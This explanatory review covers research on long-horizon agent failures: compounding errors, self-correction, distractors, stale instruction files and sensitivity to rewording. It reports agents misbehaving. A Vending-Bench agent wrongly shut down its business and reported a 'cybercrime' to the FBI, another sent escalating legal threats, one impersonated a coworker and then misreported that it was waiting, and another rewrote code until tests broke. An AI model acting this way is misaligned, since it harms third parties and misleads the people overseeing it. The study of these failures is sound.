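The paper offers this as an intuition and does not fit it to data, but it helps show what self-conditioning does. Suppose q is 1% and c is 5 percentage points. By step 50, the average error rate is 10.9%. The agent still has a 61% chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake, the same as an agent whose errors are independent. But it makes about 2.1 mistakes per run on average instead of 0.5, and all the extra mistakes come after an earlier one in the same run.

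Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) report in *The Deterministic Horizon* that when models solved puzzles step by step, a mistake at one step raised the chance of a mistake at the next. The puzzles required keeping exact track of changes, such as putting a row of items into a given order through a series of moves.

Guo and colleagues also argue that the error rate rises with length even when every earlier step is correct. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 moves and 34% of those that needed 30. At a constant error rate per move, it would have solved 47% of the longer puzzles. Those puzzles may be harder in other ways, since the model has to find the moves as well as carry them out.

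How much the extra mistakes matter depends on the task. One mistake ruins a running total, but research agents often succeed despite several. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), 36.9% of successful runs contained errors. Models can also recover within a single piece of reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted an error into a model's written reasoning and made the model continue from there. The error led to a wrong answer in only 28% of cases. Self-conditioning makes a second and third mistake more likely, which does more harm when the first hasn't already ruined the task.

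### Do newer models still do it?

The running-sum test let thinking models ignore their past answers. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, made the mistakes harder to ignore. They showed 11 thinking models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check each solution, and then asked for a new one. The wrong solutions came from strong models with public weights. These are some of the results for 13 problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, as percentages of correct answers over 16 attempts at each problem:

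| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |

The losses for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are small and uneven. On another competition, GPT-5 did slightly better after seeing one wrong draft. The smaller GPT-OSS model lost more than half its accuracy. Extra length can't be the main reason for the losses, because correct drafts generally raised accuracy.

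Accuracy still dropped substantially on most tasks when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong, so failure to spot the mistakes doesn't fully explain the problem. Cheng and colleagues looked for copying in the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The models' sequence of operations was closer to the wrong draft's when they had seen the draft than when they hadn't.

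These drafts came from other models, so most of this experiment tests the effect of wrong text in general. In one part, though, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own previous answer, and its accuracy declined from round to round. Taking a majority vote over fresh attempts steadily improved accuracy.

This makes the 2025 result for thinking models look narrower. The models resisted earlier mistakes when they could redo the whole calculation from clean inputs, but many did much worse when they had to read a flawed solution closely. Agents often have to do that, for example when they revise their own code.

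Other tests put mistakes into the model's own earlier turns. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), researchers gave models spatial puzzles 50 times each, with and without two wrong earlier answers in the conversation, and compared how often each model solved each puzzle in the two conditions. For GPT-4.1 the correlation was only 0.13, so its usual success rate on a puzzle barely predicted its success rate after the wrong answers. The correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It measures only whether the same puzzles stayed relatively easy or hard for a model, so it could be high even if accuracy fell on every puzzle.

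An earlier answer can affect a later one even if it was correct and about a different question. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) put a "Yes" or "No" into the model's previous turn, as its reply to a question such as "Is chess a game?", and found that this shifted the odds of its answer to a different question. The conversation contained no instruction to be consistent.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that agents built on small models became more likely to repeat a tool request after it failed. The failed request also became more likely relative to the correct one, which usually differed in a single name or value, so copying from the context did not just raise the chance of every similar request equally. In a large fraction of cases, the failed request became the model's most likely next action, which it had never been before the failure.

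### Mistakes in real agent work

The evidence from messier, more realistic tasks is weaker than the evidence from sums and puzzles. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed agent runs and looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes until the run failed. They estimated that about 20% of failures looked like self-conditioning in GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 48% in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and 33% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. One WebShop agent got stuck rewording its search and paging through irrelevant products.

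The researchers warn that it is often a matter of opinion whether a step in such tasks is correct. Mistakes can also cluster without one causing the next. A typist who makes one typo is more likely to make another in the same paragraph, perhaps only because the typist is tired. Similarly, an agent may fail twice because the task is hard.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that agents are more likely to err after a mistake. When GPT-4 worked as a coding agent in a system called SWE-agent, its attempts to edit a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after one edit had failed. Failed edits probably cluster in difficult files, which would explain some of the drop. A better comparison, from repeated runs of a test of multi-tool agents called Toolathlon, accounts for differences between models and tasks. After a tool request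 that strayed from the standard route, the next request was 22.7 percentage points more likely to stray.

Even that could have more than one cause. A wrong action can leave an agent in an unfamiliar situation, where the right next action is harder to find, without making the model any more error-prone. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Those reports were reasonable enough given its false assumption that it had asked the right person.

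Mistakes tend to start early in failed runs. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), people marked the first mistake in agent runs of 20 to 200 steps. The median was step 14 or earlier in every set of runs for which the study gives one. Wang and colleagues had Claude analyse 95 failed runs and found that the original fault typically appeared 18% of the way through. So in a typical failed run, the agent does most of its work after the first mistake, which leaves plenty of time for both inheritance and self-conditioning to affect later steps.

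The newest models still do worse on longer chains of steps. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) asks models to write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event must physically cause the next. With 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth of what it scored on short sequences, and so did Claude Fable 5.1 when it ran in the Claude Code harness. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less in OpenAI's Codex harness, so the software around the model evidently matters. These scores combine the effects of self-conditioning, length, difficulty and inherited mistakes. Separating these effects would require a test like the one Sinha and colleagues ran on Qwen3, which used histories of equal length that differed only in how many mistakes they contained.

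## Can agents notice and repair their own mistakes?

Self-conditioning would do little harm if agents caught each mistake soon after making it. Whether they do depends largely on where the evidence of the mistake comes from. A coding agent that runs a test and sees it fail has feedback from outside the model. An agent that only rereads its work has to rely on the same judgement that produced the mistake. Researchers call repair without outside feedback intrinsic self-correction, and in 2023 it tended to make answers worse. Thinking models now correct themselves far more often, but an agent also has to deal with what its mistake has already done to files, money and other people.

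### Reviewing an answer without help

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems and then answer again in light of the review. In one version, software compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the process as soon as they matched. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to change anything. These are the percentages of correct answers after up to two rounds of review:

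| Model and test | First answer | Reviewed with answer key | Reviewed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Accuracy can't fall when the software uses an answer key to stop the model from revising correct answers. Some earlier studies that reported successful self-correction had used such a key. Without one, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the mathematics problems, and when it did change the result, it made a right answer wrong more often than the reverse. The common-sense questions were multiple choice with plausible wrong options, and asking the model to look for problems apparently pushed it towards one of them. GPT-4-Turbo ended below its starting accuracy with all three wordings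 of the request that the researchers tried.

Some simple algebra shows why review is risky for a good model. Suppose a model gets a fraction a of its answers right, and that review fixes a fraction f of the wrong ones and spoils a fraction s of the right ones. Its accuracy after the review is

a′ = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)f

Self-correction raises a model's accuracy, a, only if f/s is greater than a/(1 − a), where f is the share of wrong answers it fixes and s is the share of right answers it spoils. At GPT-3.5's 75.9% accuracy on mathematics, f must be more than 3 times s. At GPT-4's 95.5%, it must be more than 21 times s. The few mistakes a strong model still makes may also be the hardest to fix. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes Li's finding that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones.

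Copies of the model were not especially good critics either. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate school mathematics problems over two rounds. The debate used nine responses per problem and reached 83.0% accuracy, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote among nine separate answers.

### What training changed

Since then, developers have moved from asking models to correct themselves to training them to do so. One method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning over several attempts at the same problem, as *AhaPro* (2026) describes. Thinking models also do much of their reviewing before they give a first answer. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared thinking models with ordinary ones from seven families and found that thinking models corrected themselves in roughly 21–55% of responses, compared with 3–15% for ordinary models. Those figures don't measure how often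 the corrections were right.

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted errors in models' written reasoning and checked the final answers. Qwen3-4B, a small thinking model, openly backtracked and recovered from 42.7% of the errors in school mathematics and 81.9% in a harder set. But on school mathematics, models in DeepSeek's R1 family reached the right answer in 55–78% of cases while leaving the planted error in place, and openly corrected it in fewer than 6%.

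Correcting a mistake without mentioning it is fine if only the final answer matters. But when an agent works in a loop, a later step or a human supervisor may rely on the original, uncorrected statement.

Finding the mistake seems to be a large part of the difficulty. *AhaPro* cites work by Tyen and colleagues in which models corrected their reasoning better when told where the error was. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) helped models find errors by having them reason in separate steps, pick out the faulty step and restart from the last good one. With a perfect outside checker to flag wrong answers, this raised accuracy by 20–40% over ordinary step-by-step reasoning. There was still a net gain without the checker, so models can now correct themselves without outside feedback. But the study also found that existing self-correction systems can introduce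 more errors than they fix.

Pessimism about self-correction persists, though it arose from experience with older models. The survey by Chen and colleagues still treats the unreliability of self-correction as one of the field's important findings, and *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) repeats the point, citing Huang's 2023 experiments. Those experiments included no thinking models, so they can't show how well current ones correct themselves.

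### Why an agent's mistakes are harder to repair

An agent's mistakes can be harder to repair than a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, which a model can discard and redo using only more computing time. An agent's false conclusion stays in its context, and the agent may overwrite a file or send an email before anyone notices the error. The reviewer is also usually the same model with the same history, so whatever made the mistake look sensible at first can do so again.

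All of this went wrong in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which used a simulated vending machine business to test whether agents stay coherent over very long jobs. Each agent started with $500 and paid a daily fee of $2. It found wholesalers by web search, ordered goods by email and sent a sub-agent, a second model with its own tools, to stock the machine and collect the cash. Each task was easy, but a run could last 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens. The agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, plus whatever it looked up in its notes.

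Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final worth of $2,218 over five runs. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, finished with $844. But Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run, and every model had runs that collapsed.

Most collapses began when the agent misread a delivery date. A supplier's email would give an expected date, and on that morning the agent assumed the goods were already in storage, though they might arrive later in the day. The sub-agent then tried to stock the machine and reported an error because there was nothing to stock. To recover, the agent only had to wait or check the inventory again.

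In its shortest run, Sonnet mistook the error for a system failure, searched for a support team that didn't exist and announced that it was closing the business. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it reported a cybercrime to the FBI. It still had $476, but it answered the harness's repeated prompts to continue by saying that the business was dead. Claude 3.5 Haiku had checked its inventory once, before a delivery arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It sent daily legal threats with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent spent about 1,300 messages describing its tool requests in ordinary sentences, which the harness couldn't execute. Self-conditioning may have kept it doing this.

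These agents did have outside feedback. The stocking error was accurate and prompt, but it showed only that something had failed, and the agents explained the failure incorrectly. A failed software test has the same limitation if the agent misunderstands what the test checks.

A few runs recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure by message 245 and did nothing useful for hundreds of messages. Around message 1,081, it reread a delivery email already in its inbox and noticed that the date was later than its failed attempt to stock the machine. It sent the sub-agent back and made some sales.

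### Did the collapses come from a full context?

Backlund and Petersson compared the average day each model stopped selling with the average day its 30,000-token memory filled up. Across nine models the correlation was only 0.167, and they concluded that growing input length alone could not explain the failures.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 but would not have filled its memory until day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation rises to about 0.81. Even that proves little, because a model that lets simulated days pass quickly will reach both events on a later date.

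The gaps between the dates are more convincing. Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after its memory had filled, while Haiku's stopped 24 days before. So sales could collapse before the memory was full, and a full memory did not quickly cause a collapse. Memory length may still have contributed, since agents built on GPT-4o mini did worse when given more memory.

### A year in business

Newer models rarely fail this way. *Vending-Bench 2*, from Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, extends the simulation to a full year and 3,000–6,000 messages. It adds suppliers who overcharge or go out of business, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds, but also gives agents better tools for notes and reminders. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average balance of $15,515. Andon Labs reports that the top models use tools at a steady rate all year. In the original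 test, every model's activity had dropped by about day 120.

By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken the lead with $16,484, according to a Chinese news item, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Scores from the two versions aren't comparable because the rules differ. The leaders still earn far less than the roughly $63,000 that a strong human strategy could make in the year, according to an Andon Labs estimate cited in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

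An agent's final balance does not show whether it made fewer mistakes or repaired more of them. *AutoVend* (2026), a related test of vending agents, notes that final outcomes generally explain little about why agents succeed or fail. Current models still make mistakes. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) notes that models misremember prices "all the time", yet the three models in that post averaged between $9,235 and $14,428. A wrong price loses an agent some money, whereas the delivery mistake of 2025 often ended the business.

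Agents also still misread events. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth, with $9,628. 新智元 reports that it recognised the test, recalled details from the paper about it, and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap. It placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices and paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs attributed only part of the poor result to this caution.

### Returning to an earlier state

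If an agent can't reason its way out of a bad situation, the harness may be able to take it back to a point before the trouble began. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a system that saves a checkpoint each time the model makes a decision. The checkpoint at step t is a pair:

d_t = (c_t, s_t)

Here c_t is the agent's context and s_t is the state of its workspace (the files it can change). When the agent judges that it is stuck, it can call a rewind tool, which lists the earlier checkpoints and describes what happened after each. The agent chooses one and writes a short note on what it has learned, such as which idea was wrong. The system restores both the context and the files to that checkpoint, adds the note to the context, and lets the agent continue.

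To test this, Zhuang and colleagues made MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering assignments adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each assignment has 5 to 12 requirements, which software checks in a fixed order. The agent never sees the list. Each time it submits its work, it learns only the first requirement it failed, and a run ends if it fails the same one five times in a row.

One assignment involved a code repository in which teammates had lost some unmerged work and someone had committed passwords. The lost work survived only in commits that no branch pointed to, and removing the passwords from the history means discarding old commits. An agent that removed the passwords first would permanently destroy the lost work.

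OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the assignments when it carried on after each failure and 87.8% when it could rewind. In two other harnesses, success rose from 58.5% to 81.7% and from 67.1% to 82.9%. In a more direct comparison, the researchers retried 50 failed runs from the same point with each method. Carrying on succeeded in 8% of them and rewinding in 30%.

One case shows why going back part of the way can be better than starting over. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library for astronomical image files and then build a catalogue, while leaving six deliberately damaged test files unchanged. With the wrong setting, the catalogue program overwrote those files with repaired versions. The agent that carried on tried to recreate the damage but couldn't match the originals. Another agent restarted from the beginning, but each restart that restored the files also erased its repairs to the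 library, and it failed 26 attempts. The agent with AgentRewind went back to before it ran the program, kept its repairs, changed the setting and met all ten requirements.

The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time:

| What the system did when GPT-5.4 rewound | Assignments completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Restored context and files, kept notes | 87.8 |
| Restored files only, kept notes | 65.9 |
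| Restored context and files, no notes | 51.2 |
| Restored context only, kept notes | 43.9 |

Two of these partial versions did worse than not rewinding. An agent with an old context and new files is working from an outdated description of its workspace. The tests ran at temperature 0, so without the notes the model would tend to make the same choice again.

MettleBench probably makes the method look more useful than it generally is. Its designers wanted long tasks that include steps ordinary tools can't reverse, where rewinding is most useful. On the full Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, the success rate rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%. The agents also had help noticing their mistakes, because the benchmark described a failed requirement after every submission. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that their system relies on such outside checks to show that an agent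 is stuck. Without them, an agent that wrongly thinks it has finished has no reason to rewind.

The researchers had a separate safety model review each action before the agent took it and reject any that looked unsafe. GPT-5.4 did markedly worse with this reviewer than without it, and GPT-5.4 mini did about the same.

### What rewinding cannot undo

AgentRewind restores only the files in the workspace, so it can't recall an email, cancel a payment or reverse a change to a database on someone else's server. If Haiku had been able to rewind to the morning of the missing delivery, it could have checked its storage again and gone back to selling drinks, but its supplier would still have received weeks of legal threats.

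Rewinding can also introduce a new kind of mistake. Suppose an agent orders 60 cans by email, discovers that it misread its sales figures and returns to a checkpoint from before the order. The restored context doesn't include the email, so unless the agent mentioned the order in its note, it may well order another 60.

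## How easily does irrelevant material distract them?

Much of the text in an agent's context is accurate but irrelevant to the current task. A coding agent may still have the log of a job it finished hours ago, and a research agent may have opened a page about a different company with a similar name. Researchers call such material a distractor, and distraction is any change it causes in the model's behavior. In 2023, adding one irrelevant sentence to a school arithmetic problem often made leading models get it wrong. Recent models mostly ignore plainly irrelevant sentences, but they still act on material that looks as if it might matter, such as an outdated instruction.

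To measure distraction, researchers give a model the same problems with and without the distractor and subtract one accuracy from the other:

D = A(problem) − A(problem + distractor)

One added sentence barely changes the length of a problem, so a large D must come from what the sentence contains. But calculating D only makes sense if the added sentence doesn't change the correct answer, which is harder to ensure than it sounds.

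### One extra sentence

Suppose Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, so she spends $48 a year. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added a sentence saying that Maria's neighbour buys shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months. OpenAI's Codex model then multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96. When the prompt told it to break the problem into parts, it applied the neighbour's 10 months to Maria and answered $960. The $96 answer shows that a distractor can do harm even when the model doesn't use its number in the calculation.

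The researchers made thousands of problems by adding irrelevant material to 100 easy ones. Codex's accuracy fell from 95.0% to 72.4%. Sentences on the same topic as the problem did more harm than unrelated ones, such as a remark about somebody's shoe size. Codex got every version it saw right for only six of the 100 original problems. That standard is harsh because each problem had about 40 versions. A model with an independent 5% chance of error on each version would get all 40 right only 13% of the time.

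*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025), an Apple study first released in 2024, found larger drops in accuracy with clauses that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Across such problems, accuracy fell by 17.5 percentage points for o1-preview, 32 for GPT-4o and 65.7 for Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as evidence that models match patterns from their training instead of reasoning.

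Another explanation is that people usually mention a detail because it matters, so a model may reasonably use the added clause. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its altered problems, so Opus wrote 945 new clauses, of which GPT-5.5 classified only 117 as irrelevant. One rejected clause said that officials had later reclassified three of a basketball player's baskets as two-pointers, which could well change his total.

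With all the clauses, the drop was almost the same as Apple's. With only the 117 clauses, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no loss. GPT-4o was the August 2024 version, so better training can't explain why its losses disappeared. One weakness of the test is that a language model chose the clauses and may have kept the ones that language models easily ignore. Ambiguity also doesn't fully excuse the answer of 185, because small kiwis still count as kiwis.

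Completely unrelated trivia seems to do even less damage. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, searched for sentences that would mislead thinking models when added to any mathematics problem. One was the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives. It left the error rate of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese thinking model, unchanged, and raised that of a smaller model trained on R1's answers by 24%. These results don't support the abstract's claim that the cat fact more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. R1's error rate did triple, from 1.5% to 4.5%, when a problem counted as failed if any of three additions produced a wrong answer. The addition that harmed R1 most was a misleading hint, such as asking whether the answer could be around 175. The additions also made R1 write more, and 16% of its responses were over twice their original length.

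### When more reasoning makes it worse

Written reasoning gives a model a chance to recognize that a sentence is irrelevant. In *DAGGER* (2026), adding irrelevant material to mathematics problems lowered ordinary models' scores by up to 41 percentage points and thinking models' scores by 14–20. The thinking models used about five times as many tokens.

But reasoning also gives a model more opportunities to use the distractor. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built problems that need almost no thought and always have the answer 2. A prompt might begin "You have an apple and an orange" and end by asking how many fruits you have. The text in between contained one to five distractors, such as statements about probabilities or fragments of Python code.

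With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right. As its reasoning got longer, its accuracy fell to about 85–90% with the numerical distractors and 80% with the code. The written reasoning shows models starting on the irrelevant details, considering the simple answer, and then going back to the details. They also tried to use every piece of information in the prompt, which is often useful. Each line of reasoning also becomes part of the context, so a long calculation about probabilities may make the model more likely to continue with probabilities.

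DeepSeek R1 appeared to do much worse. With five distractors, its accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its responses got longer. However, R1 chose how long to reason in that test, so it may have reasoned for longer because it was already confused. When the researchers set the amount of reasoning, R1's accuracy did not fall this way, but Opus 4's still did. So there is good evidence that longer reasoning itself harmed Opus 4's accuracy, but much weaker evidence that it harmed R1's.

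Longer reasoning didn't lower accuracy on the school problems from Shi and colleagues. OpenAI's o3 became more accurate with more reasoning when the distractors were Python code. The fruit problems are unusual because a model that answers immediately is already right, so more reasoning can hardly improve the result. Newer models have replaced all the ones tested.

### Distractors in an agent's work

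Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added distractors to 11 existing tests, including one in which an agent uses tools to handle customer requests for a simulated shop. The distractor was a random document, a random conversation between another user and a chatbot, or a text that a language model had written to resemble the task. These are the scores on the shop test:

| Model | No distractor | Random document | Random conversation | Look-alike text |
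|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.8 | 56.9 | 32.2 | 25.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 63.9 | 36.1 | 36.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 53.9 | 42.6 | 41.7 | 24.3 |

The look-alike text hurt every model's performance the most. The random conversation hurt Gemini's far more than the random document did, perhaps because an agent talking to a customer can mistake an earlier chat for part of the same request.

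Search agents face a similar problem when only one of several nearly identical pages is right. On a test that requires combining facts from several documents, look-alike distractors cut Gemini's score from 84 to 33 but GPT-OSS-120B's only from 77 to 72. Across the tests, accuracy fell and reasoning got longer as distractors became more similar to the question. Longer distractors did not lengthen the reasoning, so the extra reasoning was not simply a response to having more to read.

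Lee and colleagues removed distractors that might help with a task, but that check would not catch text that could reasonably mislead a careful person. Some of the drop may therefore come from ambiguity, as with the kiwis.

Giving the models tools such as search and a calculator raised their scores on the clean tests, but when there were distractors, the agents did worse than the models without tools. An agent may treat a distractor as evidence, base its next search on it, and fill its context with more irrelevant pages. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) found that errors and clutter in tool results hurt agents' performance more than messy requests from users did. An agent can often work out what a badly worded request means, but it may have no other way to find out what a tool should have returned.

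### Instructions that have gone out of date

Coding agents usually read an instruction file at the start of each session. Teams use it to record how the project works. In one survey of 441 company repositories, developers never changed 73.8% of these files after adding them. If a team later switches from Python's "print" command to a logging system for status messages, the file may still contain the instruction to use "print".

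Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file called for one convention and all the existing code followed another. Each project came with a feature request that required four or five choices between the two conventions. Each convention appeared in the file for some projects and in the code for others, so a model's own preference couldn't decide the result. They tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Sol.

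The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict between the two in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex mentioned it in only two of 80 runs. In 20 runs, Codex rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how the two sources reach the model. The harness presents the file as an instruction, while the code arrives as the result of a tool request. Developers train models to prioritize instructions over tool results so that text on a web page can't take control of an agent. If this explanation is right, the agents were obeying an order that nobody had withdrawn, as a new human employee might.

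The researchers then repeated the test with one sentence added to the user's instruction file, telling agents to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the documentation and to report each disagreement. The agents now followed the code in 91.4% of their choices, rewrote nothing and passed every test. But the file was the outdated source in all 40 projects. If a team had just adopted logging and updated the file first, agents following the same sentence would keep using "print".

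An outdated line in an instruction file doesn't always mislead an agent. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), agents used an outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs and an outdated procedure in 55 of 80, but never went to an outdated file location in 84 runs, because they quickly found the right file. When the researchers deleted the line about the procedure, agents still guessed the old procedure in 20 of 80 runs, so the line does not account for all 55. Agents also differ widely in how often they carry out unrelated instructions they find in project files, a behavior attackers can exploit. In *No More, No Less* (Mavali, Pape and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 ignored 94% of these instructions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored only 12%.

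### Filtering and clearing

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore irrelevant information, which raised Codex's accuracy on the 2023 arithmetic problems from 72.4% to 77.8%. A majority vote over 20 answers worked better and reached 88.1%. Lee and colleagues found that prompting barely helped their models. Using a language model to tidy the context did little better, since it sometimes removed information the task needed.

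Training helped more. Lee and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers and for picking out the useful passage before answering. With look-alike distractors, the average score of Qwen3-4B, a small model, rose from 24.6 to 33.4. Rewarding correct answers alone raised it to 31.5, so the reward for finding the passage added only 1.9 points. The larger Qwen3-30B went from 41.6 to 44.4.

A harness can also replace old tool results with a short placeholder while keeping the agent's reasoning and a record of its requests. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) tested this on coding agents and compared it with having a model summarise each agent's history. Agents using Qwen3-Coder 480B solved 54.8% of tasks with placeholders and 53.8% with summaries, and the placeholders cost less.

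Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, tried the method on agents that answer hard research questions. Tool results made up more than 85% of the text in these searches. The harness kept results from the latest five turns and any error messages, and the agent could reopen a cleared page. With the best search tool, Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy rose from 62.9% to 74.6%. Stronger agents generally gained less. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy barely changed, from 79.4% to 79.5%, and on another test, GAIA, it fell from 72.8% to 68.0%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that strong models already ignore most useless results, so clearing mainly deprives them of useful ones. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash started at 80.5% and still gained 3.8 points.

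These gains don't measure distraction alone, because clearing old results also leaves room for more work. With clearing, Qwen3.5-35B made about 54 more tool requests per question than without it. GPT-OSS-120B made about 69 more and gained 0.1 points.

Sub-agents keep unrelated material out of the main agent's context from the start, though they had mixed results in Xia and colleagues' long searches. If a sub-agent mistakes a look-alike page for the right one, it reports the content as a finding, and the main agent doesn't see the page itself, which might have revealed the mistake.

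## Does rewording an order change what agents do?

A clear order with nothing irrelevant in it can still be worded in many ways. One customer asks an agent to "cancel my subscription" and another asks it to "end my plan". Paraphrase sensitivity is a model's tendency to behave differently when the wording of a request changes but the meaning doesn't. In a firm of copies, two agents could act differently on the same order because their managers phrased it differently. Early tests found very large effects, partly because of how researchers scored the answers. Better tests still find that rewording changes many individual results, especially in small models.

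### Measuring the effect

Researchers write several versions of one request, keep the model, tools and scoring the same, and record whether the model succeeds with each version. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, call the share of successful versions the request's accessibility:

A = (y_1 + y_2 + … + y_m) / m

Here m is the number of wordings, and y_i is 1 if the model succeeds with wording i and 0 if it fails. A value of 0 or 1 means that the result was the same for every wording tested. A value in between means that the result depended on the wording or on chance.

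A model can answer the same wording differently on two occasions by chance. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10–34% of the variation in models' output to these chance differences. A researcher who takes one answer per wording could easily mistake one of them for an effect of the wording.

To separate the effect of wording from random variation, Faghih and colleagues gave four models seven wordings of each question and collected five answers to each wording. They then measured how often one answer in a pair was right and the other wrong. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, this happened more often between answers to different wordings than between repeated answers to the same wording. For the small model Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the rates were 17.2% between different wordings and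 6.6% within the same wording. In the one exception, the model got only about 1% of the questions right, which left little room for its answers to differ.

Suppose an agent carries out an order under 60% of its possible wordings. A user who can try five wordings has a 99% chance (1 − 0.4^5) of succeeding at least once. But if five managers each phrase the order differently, the chance that all five succeed is 8% (0.6^5). A test that repeats one wording five times would miss some of this risk.

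A test of rewording also needs prompts that mean the same thing, and researchers sometimes get this wrong. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, asked three models to pick 20 promising genes from a table, using two prompts described as semantically equivalent. GPT-5.2's two lists shared 17 genes, Gemini 3's shared three and Claude Opus 4.5's were identical. But one prompt asked the model to consider both the size of each gene's effect and the statistical evidence, while the other told it to rank primarily by size. Gemini's lists may have differed because it followed two different orders, and Claude may have missed the difference between the prompts.

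Automatic checks can miss such changes too. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a study of robots, a numerical measure of similarity rated two instructions as very close even though the rewording replaced "place" with "drop". A model that judged proposed rewordings rejected it. Faghih and colleagues also had people check a sample of their rewordings, and they agreed with the automatic verdicts about 97% of the time.

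### The dispute over scoring

Some of the largest reported effects came from changing a prompt's formatting without changing its words. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) reformatted prompts that contained a few worked examples. The accuracy of Llama 2 13B, a small model from Meta, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions were also sensitive to formatting.

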